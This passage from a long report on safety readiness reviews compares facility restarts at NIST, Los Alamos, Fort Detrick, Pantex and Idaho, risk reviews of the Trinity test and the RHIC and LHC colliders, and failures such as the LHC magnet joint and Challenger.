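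NIST's restart conditions addressed the causes of its accident more directly. They covered how fuel was latched, the staff who latched it and the organisation around them, and the NRC kept inspecting after the restart. This seems better than relying on the state of an idle facility. But unlatched elements are rare, so a few months of operation without another is very weak evidence that the changes worked. At Fort Detrick, inspectors could examine the new wastewater treatment directly. It was harder to judge whether staff would keep following the containment rules after the inspectors left, and Los Alamos is a reason not to infer this from a successful inspection alone.

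### Did the conditions spread to unrelated problems?

A regulator that can keep a facility shut has strong bargaining power over its operator. It could use the restart to settle old complaints unrelated to the shutdown, and the operator might agree to almost anything to reopen.

For years, the Safety Board had wanted Los Alamos to have a ventilation system that would keep working after an earthquake and contain any plutonium released by a fire, but nobody made this a condition of the restart. The upgrade lost its dedicated funding in 2016, the year the restart project ended (Verhaagen and Plaue, 2016, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 30, 2016*). DOE abandoned the plan in 2022, and DNFSB (2025) reported long delays to other projects that would protect the fire suppression system and glove boxes against earthquakes.

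The restart took staff away from other safety work. The laboratory had been running two vault rooms under a temporary safety justification since December 2012. According to DNFSB, it could not complete the evaluations needed to replace that justification on time, partly because its few criticality analysts were busy with the restart. Scrutiny increased when NNSA and the laboratory introduced formal readiness assessments a year into the pause, but these covered the operations that had stopped.

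The Safety Board has no power to keep a facility shut, so it could not have delayed the restart until the ventilation was improved. NNSA had that power but also wanted the plutonium work done. It put pressure on the contractor by cutting its fee instead. In August 2015, DOE cited the contractor for criticality safety failures going back to 2006. *DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) explains that DOE proposed no further penalty because NNSA had already cut the fee.

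The claim fits NIST better. The NRC had full control over the restart, and its conditions ranged from a fuel latch to the organisation's culture. One test of whether a condition is related to the accident is whether it would have made the accident less likely or less harmful. Better latching procedures, training and emergency response clearly pass. Safety culture is harder to judge because it can be stretched to cover almost anything, but NIST itself included cultural and organisational changes among its corrective actions. An operator with an idle reactor has good reason to agree with its regulator, so NIST's agreement is only moderate evidence that the conditions were fair. However, the NRC allowed the restart while corrective actions were still under way, and it did not make the restart wait for upgrades that NIST planned to install during another shutdown about a year later.

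At Fort Detrick, the inspectors' list covered the handling of infected animals as well as the wastewater system that had started the trouble, and both fall under the same biosafety rules. The Pentagon was also withholding about 71% of the $104 million it had budgeted for Fort Detrick and another Army laboratory in fiscal 2020, because of unrelated concerns about financial management. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) reported that this dispute was continuing when the safety restrictions ended. The CDC restored the registration without waiting for the Army to resolve the financial concerns, which were outside the CDC's responsibility.

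Regulators could guard against both failures by writing down the cause that each restart condition is meant to correct. The operator could challenge any condition without a listed cause, since it may be an old complaint. A cause that no condition addresses, such as the unclear responsibilities at Los Alamos, would need either a new condition or a named person to deal with it after the restart and a date for checking the result.

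## Reviews of experiments feared to cause an unprecedented catastrophe

On a few occasions, physicists have had to judge an experiment that some people feared would cause an unprecedented disaster, such as burning up the atmosphere or destroying the Earth. An ordinary readiness review compares a facility with an approved analysis of familiar hazards, and the reviewers of a restart have a past accident to study. The physicists had neither, so they had to rely on calculation and evidence from nature. Starting in small steps offered little protection, because a single explosion or particle collision might be enough to cause the disaster.

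### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air

In 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air, cause more fusion there and spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided to continue work on the bomb while they tried to work out the risk.

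Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and Teller later had Emil Konopinski study it in more detail. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that before the first test, in July 1945, he was completely certain the air would not ignite.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the reaction can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than the region loses energy. Hot electrons cause the main loss by giving off X-rays that escape through the air. The three physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor", so a region with a safety factor above 1 would cool. They found that losses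 always exceeded production, even on pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react.

The margin shrank as the temperature rose, so larger bombs would reduce it. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the three physicists also conceded that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

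In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Their assumptions had therefore left a real safety margin, but this was confirmed only years after the test. Teller, Konopinski and Bethe were also all working on the bomb, so none was independent in the sense that DOE later required of its reviewers.

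It is unclear whether anyone set a limit on the risk. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But the 1946 report contains no probability, and Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir, which casts some doubt on the interview itself. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected it.

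### Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A routine accelerator review could cover its shielding and interlocks, but some people worried that the collisions might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this idea in a published letter but added, apparently as an afterthought, that collisions might produce "strangelets". Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster implausible too, but the letter prompted many more questions in the press.

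Wilczek, of the Institute for Advanced Study, then joined Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT and Jack Sandweiss of Yale in reviewing the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three fears:

- A collision might squeeze matter into a black hole, which would then swallow the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent collision could tip it into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
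- A collision might produce a strangelet, a small lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would absorb nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet.

The reviewers calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force, far too weak to make a black hole. To assess whether the collisions could destabilise empty space, they relied on cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei and other particles from space. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If such collisions were dangerous, one of the natural ones would almost certainly have destabilised space already.

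A strangelet disaster would require four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump, and the stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged, because a positively charged strangelet would repel ordinary nuclei. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface. Iron nuclei from space had struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times, at energies matching those of an earlier accelerator, without turning the Moon into strange matter.

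The reviewers saw no reason to delay the collider. Kent believed that the US government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the review's first version.

### The Large Hadron Collider and cosmic rays

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced the same fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach much higher energies. Its managers obtained a safety report from a panel of physicists in 2003 and later asked a second group to update it. That group, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* in 2008. Four of its five members worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth worked at a research institute in Moscow. CERN both chose the reviewers and decided whether to start the machine.

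Their main argument compares the collider with nature:

1. Each LHC proton would carry up to 7 TeV of energy (7 trillion electronvolts), so a head-on collision would have 14 TeV available to make new particles. A cosmic ray hits a proton that is almost still, and most of its energy goes into carrying the products forward. The available energy *E*\* is given approximately by *E*\*² = 2*mE*, where *E* is the energy of the cosmic ray and *m* is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Reaching 14 TeV therefore takes a cosmic ray of about 100,000 TeV.
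2. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²².
3. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its planned lifetime. Nature has therefore carried out the LHC's programme on Earth about 100,000 times.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has been through the equivalent of a billion LHC programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the figure is about 10³¹.
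5. The Earth, the Sun and the other stars still exist, so these collisions are not dangerous.

This conclusion does not hold for every kind of particle. The LHC's two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a heavy particle created in a collision may be almost at rest. The same particle created by a cosmic ray would be carried forward by the ray's momentum at nearly the speed of light. Giddings and Mangano calculated in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) that a 14 TeV black hole created by a cosmic ray would have about 7,000 times as much energy as it would at rest. If it had no electric charge, it could cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds and leave without doing noticeable harm. A black hole from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, and it would then have billions of years to grow.

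Brookhaven's argument from the Moon had the same weakness, because a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before it could grow. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on and leave slow products, which would eventually drift into new stars. A dangerous strangelet would make its star explode, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth.

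The first argument that black holes would be harmless relied on Hawking radiation, a process by which physicists expect any black hole this small to evaporate almost instantly. No experiment had detected it directly, so Giddings and Mangano considered what would happen if it did not exist. Electric forces would stop even a fast charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is good evidence against danger from charged black holes. For neutral black holes, they used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they could stop even a fast one. The black hole would then consume the star, yet some of these stars have survived for over a billion years.

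The LHC could make black holes only if gravity became much stronger at very short distances, as in some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space. Giddings and Mangano found that if gravity returned to its normal behaviour at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun died. If gravity changed at any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, dense stars would have died much younger than the ones astronomers see. The two ranges overlap, so no distance allows a black hole that would destroy the Earth but spare the stars. They also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the growth rate.

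The result does not automatically apply to a more powerful machine, so *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

Ellis and colleagues assessed the risk from strangelets using data from RHIC, which had been running for several years. The particles it produced matched what physicists would expect from matter at more than a trillion degrees, hot enough to break up almost any strangelet. The LHC would be at least as hot and would have a lower density of the particles needed to form one. The first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial test of this model, so CERN could check the reasoning early, but only after collisions had begun.

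### How small a risk is acceptable

None of these reviews set an acceptable probability of catastrophe in advance. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the four physicists wrote that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this claim after criticism from Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, and said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. But Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version in April 2003, and Kent knew of no attempt to get new authorisation based on the revised one.

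An upper limit is the largest risk consistent with the evidence, and the true risk may be zero. Kent tested a limit by asking whether people would go ahead if the risk were actually that large. Dar and colleagues had given a main limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years of running RHIC. For a world population of 6 billion, that limit means 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in the revised Brookhaven review, 10⁻⁵, means 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

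Alvaro De Rujula, who led a CERN panel on the subject, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. The product would be a bad forecast, because an upper limit is not an estimate. But Kent used it to judge whether the limit was reassuring without the theoretical arguments, and the multiplication is reasonable for that purpose.

Kent also compared the limits with British guidance on radioactive waste, which treated a risk of one in a million per year as too high for an event that might kill about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and below 10⁻²² if future generations were counted. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser test that would accept any risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that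 a natural risk does not usually justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

A fairer objection is that Kent's figures leave out the benefits of the research. Kent partly accepted this but pointed out that weighing risks against benefits is different from calling the risks negligible. Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. This is the same precaution as writing down the acceptable range before a hold point.

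### The chance that the argument is wrong

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is useful only if people can trust an argument to that degree. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that they usually can't. When a safety report gives the probability of a disaster, it assumes that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

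P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster given in the report, which assumes the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of disaster, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

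Other numbers give very different results:

| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| More reassuring calculation | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Second, independent argument that fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 that both fail | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 90 million |
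| Flaws that almost never matter | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

In this example, making the calculated probability of catastrophe a thousand times smaller barely reduces the risk, while adding a second argument reduces it about ninetyfold. The second argument has to be independent, because two arguments that rely on the same mistaken theory can both fail.

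There is good evidence that serious flaws in such analyses occur more often than one time in a billion. The analysis by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give an overall chance of error of about 0.3%. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common in the universe.

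Nuclear weapons designers also made a serious error in an experiment they knew was dangerous. They left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model of the 1954 Castle Bravo test, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The case for the LHC had changed too. The reasons Wilczek gave in 1999 for ruling out black holes weakened as string theory developed, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). CERN's 2003 panel relied instead on the argument that black holes would evaporate, and the 2008 analysis added the argument from dense stars. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats these changes as a reason for caution. Reviewers should revise an argument when the theory changes, and the 2008 version was by far the strongest. But the earlier reviewers had also been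 confident, so their confidence was not a reliable sign that the argument would last.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could assume such a low figure without a substantial argument for it, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final word.

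Many physicists would probably find 0.15% far too high. Jaffe and colleagues had objected that no limit on the risk is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and that a loophole in the argument from the Moon does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Dar and colleagues also observed that someone can always invent a hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. Even after correcting the gap they had found, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

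These replies work well against far-fetched mechanisms but less well against unnoticed mistakes. The formula can't settle the matter either, because its result depends heavily on a number nobody knows how to measure, so it is more useful for deciding what further work a review needs. Ord and colleagues said Giddings and Mangano took the right approach, because the argument from dense stars still works if the theory of evaporation is wrong. They also recommended that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively. Such a team would be more convincing if the laboratory proposing the experiment did not choose or employ the team's members.

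## What the reviews caught and what they missed

Ordinary readiness reviews have a much longer record than reviews of imagined catastrophes, but it is hard to tell how much safety they add because nobody has compared similar facilities run with and without them. The record consists of problems found, approvals refused, and accidents at operations that had passed review.

A finding is good evidence that a fault existed after managers had called the facility ready, but it isn't evidence that the fault would have caused an accident or that the staff would not have noticed it a week later. A refusal to approve the work is more informative, because the work would probably have begun in that condition if only the managers' judgment had been required. An accident after approval is evidence that the reviewers missed something or that someone accepted a risk they shouldn't have. One accident is little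 evidence of how often such failures happen.

An accident-free record is also weak evidence that reviews help. Suppose that without reviews, one start in 200 leads to a serious accident, and that reviews halve that rate. The chance of having no serious accident in 100 starts would be about 61% without reviews and 78% with them, so a clean record would be likely either way.

Most of the detailed accounts come from the Safety Board, whose staff watch reviews at defence sites. They have more reason to write a long letter about a bad review than a good one, so bad reviews are probably overrepresented. Fewer accounts are also available now. The Board's resident inspectors wrote 249 weekly reports in fiscal 2025 (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*), but the Board also lost its quorum that year. In 2026 it stopped posting the weekly reports while it worked with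 DOE on a review of sensitive documents (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). The Board also told Congress that DOE had explicitly denied some of its requests for access (DNFSB, 2026). Outsiders may therefore have little evidence for judging the orders of August 2026.

### A refusal at Pantex

In January 1993, a DOE team reviewed a new operation at Pantex, the Texas plant that takes nuclear weapons apart. The contractor, Mason & Hanger, wanted to prepare W79 nuclear artillery shells for disposal. Workers would remove a valve and other hardware from each shell, weld on a metal cap and test the weld. At the closing meeting, the team leader declined to recommend starting the operation. Conway (1993) agreed that preparations were deficient and thought the team had generally been thorough.

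The main problem was the safety analysis. The contractor's reviewers had listed six deficiencies in it that had to be corrected before work began. DOE's team then found five more, some in areas the contractor's team had covered. This is direct evidence that a second team can find deficiencies the first one missed, although a single team with more time might have found some of them.

Others had already noticed the weakness. A DOE advisory committee criticised the plant's safety documents in 1989, and GAO reported in 1991 that Pantex had completed fewer than half of its required analyses. A DOE appraisal and the Board's own staff raised the subject again in 1992. The readiness review therefore added little to the general diagnosis, but it had the advantage that a start depended on it.

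Despite the refusal, the plant carried out the operation on five weapons in the summer of 1993 under a special authorisation from DOE's Albuquerque office (Conway, 1994). The office relied on explosive safety studies and on temporary measures to compensate for the deficiencies. This may have been a reasonable exception, since five weapons carry less risk than a whole programme, but it also means that DOE could bypass its own review team.

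Mason & Hanger declared itself ready again on 5 January 1994, and DOE's local office agreed 19 days later. When a DOE team returned in February, the Board's staff saw little progress. The operators and their supervisor did not know what a "critical system" was. One such system, the ventilation controls, failed during operations, and nobody formally declared the work area out of service or asked for a repair.

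The contractor's reviewers had also pointed out that the checklist for opening the work area omitted some required safety checks, giving the backup power supply as an example. The contractor corrected that example when it revised its procedures, but the checklist still omitted the fire detection system.

Two members of the returning team had some direct responsibility for the work they were reviewing, and another lacked a suitable background for judging training. In both years the reviewers assessed DOE's on-site representative but not the other DOE field staff who directed the contractor. The Board had asked in 1992 for those staff to be assessed.

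### Declaring readiness too early

Pantex was still starting reviews too early almost five years later. On the same day in December 1998, two teams there suspended their reviews because the contractor had not met the prerequisites. One review covered work to extend the life of the W87 missile warhead, and the other covered the dismantling of the older W56. Conway (1999) sent DOE a staff report on how this had happened.

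The W87 team knew from the start that some of the documents and analyses it needed did not exist. According to the Board's staff, it "bowed to schedule pressure from line management" and tried to do the review anyway. After several days the members realised they could not cover everything in their plan. Two earlier internal reviews had produced 21 and 13 pre-start findings. Some of the later findings resembled the earlier ones, so the project had probably not corrected the causes.

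The W56 review failed because someone had closed a finding by mistake. In September 1998, a joint team from DOE and the contractor made 44 pre-start findings and said the process was not ready. One finding was that nobody had approved the hazard analysis or the document listing the safety controls, so the reviewers couldn't check whether those controls had reached the people doing the work. The joint team later reported this finding as closed without rechecking it, because its members were confused about what they had done. The team that reviewed the process in December found so many problems with the controls that its leader questioned the closure and recommended stopping.

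Both suspensions prevented a premature start. But managers had also failed by letting the reviews begin, and the Board's staff listed four other recent cases of this at Pantex. The staff thought that a series of poor, early reviews wasted time and made people less willing to support reviews at all.

In Nevada, managers made the same mistake for a different reason. The Waste Examination Facility repackaged waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. Its contractor, Bechtel Nevada, wanted to keep more radioactive material in each container, which would raise the facility to hazard category 3. Until 2001 DOE's local office regarded only one building in the area as a nuclear facility, and Bechtel didn't run it, so Bechtel's contract contained no requirements for nuclear facilities.

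Bechtel's own review lasted several months. Conway (2002) forwarded a report in which staff judged almost every part of it deficient. The reviewers began before the facility was ready, wrote no criteria, did not base their judgment on watching people work, and issued no report. They recorded many noteworthy problems in their minutes, but the contractor did not resolve them adequately. DOE's local office accepted the declaration of readiness and began its own review on 10 December 2001.

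After the third day Bechtel asked DOE to stop. Operators had not practised the safety checks they were supposed to perform, and most of the checks had no written procedure. DOE's reviewers saw this quickly and deserve more credit than its managers, who could have learned much of it from the contractor's minutes. The Board's staff also thought DOE's representative at the facility did not know its safety documents well enough.

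At Rocky Flats, Pantex and Nevada, managers allowed a review to begin before the preparations were complete. Schedule pressure explains the W87 case, and the Nevada managers seem not to have understood what a nuclear facility needed. Another likely reason is that managers lose little by declaring readiness early. The work starts sooner if the reviewers find few faults, and if they find many, the managers get a list of things to correct without having to compile it themselves.

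DOE could change this by making a contractor wait several months after a failed review, or by reducing its fee. Managers might then hide problems from the reviewers. A penalty for unmet prerequisites would be safer than a penalty for findings, because anyone can check a specific prerequisite and managers would have less to gain from hiding problems.

### Counting the findings

Recent DOE reviews have produced fewer pre-start findings than the Pantex reviews of the 1990s:

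| Review | Conducted by | Pre-start findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pantex, W56 dismantling, 1998 | DOE and contractor | 44 |
| Pantex, W87 self-assessment, 1998 | Contractor | 13 |
| Idaho, waste treatment plant, 2014 | DOE | 5 |
| Pantex, new weapon operations, 2025 | Contractor | 3 |
| Nevada, Device Assembly Facility, 2025–26 | DOE | 9 |

The three findings at Pantex in 2025 were fairly modest. Exchange Monitor's *Pantex readiness assessment turns up issues, DNFSB says* (2025) lists a hose that could whip about and lacked the required controls, special tools with incomplete documents, and electrical equipment without marks showing it had passed its tests. Because a missing mark could mean either that a label fell off or that nobody did the test, there is good reason to check before people work on nuclear weapons. DOE began its own review in August, with demonstrations on a training unit and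 plans for an emergency drill, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending August 29, 2025* (2025).

The Nevada review concerned a new operation, the Enhanced Staging Program. In October 2025 DOE's team watched a drill and demonstrations similar to those that the contractor's reviewers had already seen. It then had to stop because government funding had lapsed, as DNFSB's *NNSS Report for October 2025* (2025) describes. DOE approved the final report on 24 February 2026, with nine pre-start findings, one post-start finding and nine suggested improvements (DNFSB). DOE's team made the nine pre-start findings after the contractor's own review, which again suggests that the second review was useful. In April the contractor was planning to start the operation in May, once it had formally resolved the findings (DNFSB).

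The totals are a poor measure of safety. One team may report five faulty procedures as five findings, while another reports them as one systematic failure. A short list can mean that the managers prepared well or that the reviewers did not look hard. The decline since 1998 could therefore reflect better preparation, different habits in writing findings, or the choice of cases.

How reviewers classify a problem also matters. In 2021 a team reviewing the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River noted another DOE office's concern that workers had too little protection, but made no recommendation. The project's managers had to write a corrective action plan only for recommendations. Several other offices later raised related concerns. The project then upgraded more than 100 alarms and more than 200 glove boxes, hoods and sections of transfer line, which delayed it, according to a staff report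 sent to DOE by Summers (2025). A recommendation in 2021 might not have prevented the delay. Although this was a design review, a suggested improvement in a readiness report could be forgotten in the same way.

Some faults lie outside the operation under review. While DOE's team was at Pantex in August 2025, a separate self-assessment found that workers had repaired a forklift's damaged wiring under a less rigorous work package than the forklift's safety role required. The planner had searched the list of safety equipment for the number on the forklift's label, but that number was out of date and the search found nothing (DNFSB). A review of new weapon operations might easily not include the forklift.

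### A waste plant in Idaho

The Integrated Waste Treatment Unit in Idaho passed two operational readiness reviews in early 2012 and failed on 16 June. It was the first plant of its kind, built to turn 900,000 gallons of radioactive liquid into a solid. Operators were testing it hot, with harmless materials, when the pressure rose and an automatic system shut the process down. The pressure then rose again and burst a disk designed to break before the equipment did. The exhaust filters also failed. The failure injured nobody, and it released no radioactive material because the operators had not yet put any waste into the plant.

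DOE's headquarters safety office had sent staff to watch DOE's review team in March. Their report, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Review of the Sodium Bearing Waste Treatment Project* (2012), came out in the month of the accident. It rates the review "adequate in all respects" and the control room operators very knowledgeable. Three groups had examined the plant or its review within a few weeks, and none had seen that the plant was unfit for its first realistic test.

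The reviews lacked evidence. DOE had planned to run the plant at high temperature with a realistic imitation of the waste before declaring construction complete. In August 2010 it replaced this with a test using heated nitrogen at a much lower temperature, and moved the realistic test to a later stage. An audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, *Management of the Startup of the Sodium-Bearing Waste Treatment Facility* (2016), examines why. Project staff told the auditors of pressure to declare the plant complete without exceeding its $571 million limit. DOE also relied on experience from a pilot plant a tenth of the size, where one of only two test runs had failed, and from a simpler plant in Tennessee.

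The reviewers watched operators respond to simulated spills, fires and alarms in a plant that had never run at its working temperature. They could judge whether operators followed the alarm procedure, but nobody knew yet which alarms the plant would produce at that temperature or what those alarms would mean.

DOE's team also did not collect some of the evidence available to it. It accepted a table-top demonstration of the high-temperature protection system instead of a live test, because the live test took several days and the contractor's reviewers had recently seen it. The team never saw the additive feed system operate. In one drill, an operator went to the wrong tank. Neither the audit nor DOE's later analysis links these gaps to the accident, so a more complete review of this kind might still have missed the design faults.

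The reviewers caught part of the problem. Both teams made pre-start findings about the startup plan, which was not cautious enough about introducing radioactive material and did not explain how senior managers would control testing after an interruption. DOE had to verify the corrections before it gave permission on 22 April. On 9 June the plant behaved abnormally, with many alarms and a badly overloaded shift supervisor. The managers continued without finding the underlying causes, and the larger failure came a week later.

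According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014), the root cause was that senior managers lacked a questioning attitude and badly wanted to get the plant running. It also concludes that both reviews met DOE's rules but were not robust enough for a first-of-a-kind plant. In 2012, the same headquarters office had thought the rigour of DOE's review was appropriate. The office made its later judgment with hindsight, but also with knowledge of how the plant had behaved.

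More independence would probably not have helped, since even the headquarters staff had no better evidence. The scope was a problem because DOE used the reviews to support its claim that the plant was complete. DOE's managers later told the DOE Office of Inspector General that such reviews were never meant to replace design reviews and acceptance tests, and that using them this way had contributed to the plant's rising cost. DOE's decision to postpone the realistic test did the most damage, and it came more than a year before the reviewers arrived. If completing that test had been a prerequisite for the review, the review would not have started.

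The auditors recommended testing with realistic materials before the readiness review of any major first-of-a-kind project. DOE's clean-up office replied that the review process did not need to change. The office was right that the reviews had a narrower purpose, but this doesn't answer the auditors' point that testing should come first.

Starting with harmless material was a sound decision, because engineers could bolt down filters that had been held only by their own weight and redesign eroded nozzles without working on radioactive equipment. *CWI Addressing Results of DOE Assessment at IWTU* (Schneider, 2014) reports that another DOE team made five pre-start findings in March 2014, before the next stage of testing, and that three of them were about how operators responded to alarms. After 2012 the reviewers had good reason to look closely at alarm response, and they found that it still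 needed work.

### The collider's faulty joint

The magnet accident at the Large Hadron Collider on 19 September 2008, during a high-current test, damaged the machine but hurt nobody. CERN (2008) announced the next day that an electrical connection between two magnets had probably melted, and that a large amount of helium had leaked into the tunnel. In its later summary, CERN quotes its Director General, Robert Aymar, calling the accident "unforeseen".

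The magnets are superconducting, so at very low temperatures they carry a current without resistance. The joints between them should have almost none. A joint with resistance *R* that carries a current *I* gives off heat at a rate of *I*²*R*. A badly made joint with a resistance of 0.2 millionths of an ohm would give off 0.2 watts at 1,000 amperes, which the surrounding helium might easily carry away, but 20 watts at 10,000 amperes. If this warms the joint until the metal stops superconducting, the resistance jumps and the heat rises much further. A test at low current could therefore miss a joint that would melt at high current.

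The CERN accident is a good example of how any review based on test records could miss a fault, though it is not a test of DOE's reviews because CERN is outside DOE's system. An outsider who read the earlier records would probably have learned no more from them than CERN's own engineers did, so the main weakness was in the evidence. Afterwards CERN improved how it assembled and checked these joints, and introduced new methods of measuring them. It also reassembled about 5% of the 10,000 joints during the shutdown (Bertinelli, Catalan Lasheras and colleagues, 2010, *Towards a Consolidation of LHC Superconducting Splices for 7 TeV Operation*).

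A reviewer could still have asked which measurement would reveal a bad joint, and what would happen to the helium if one failed. These questions are about the scope of a review, and a reviewer can ask them without having seen a suspicious test result. The report on collision safety that CERN's physicists published that year provided no evidence about the joints, although people might easily have taken it as a sign that the whole machine was safe.

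### Challenger

Engineers had much of the decisive evidence before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, unlike in Idaho and at CERN, where nobody had it before the test. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986 and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

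In NASA's flight readiness process, contractors certified their hardware in writing, NASA's project managers endorsed the certificates, and the results went through the shuttle program manager to a conference of senior officials about two weeks before launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that everyone had followed the procedure for the Challenger flight. Yet the paperwork, which was several inches thick, contained no reference to the problems with the O-rings.

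NASA had restricted launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage. Lawrence Mulloy, its manager for the boosters, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings, and some earlier reviews had discussed them, but the Commission found that senior officials had not learned how serious the concern was. The separate system for tracking anomalies also missed the O-ring erosion, because the booster project did not classify it as an anomaly.

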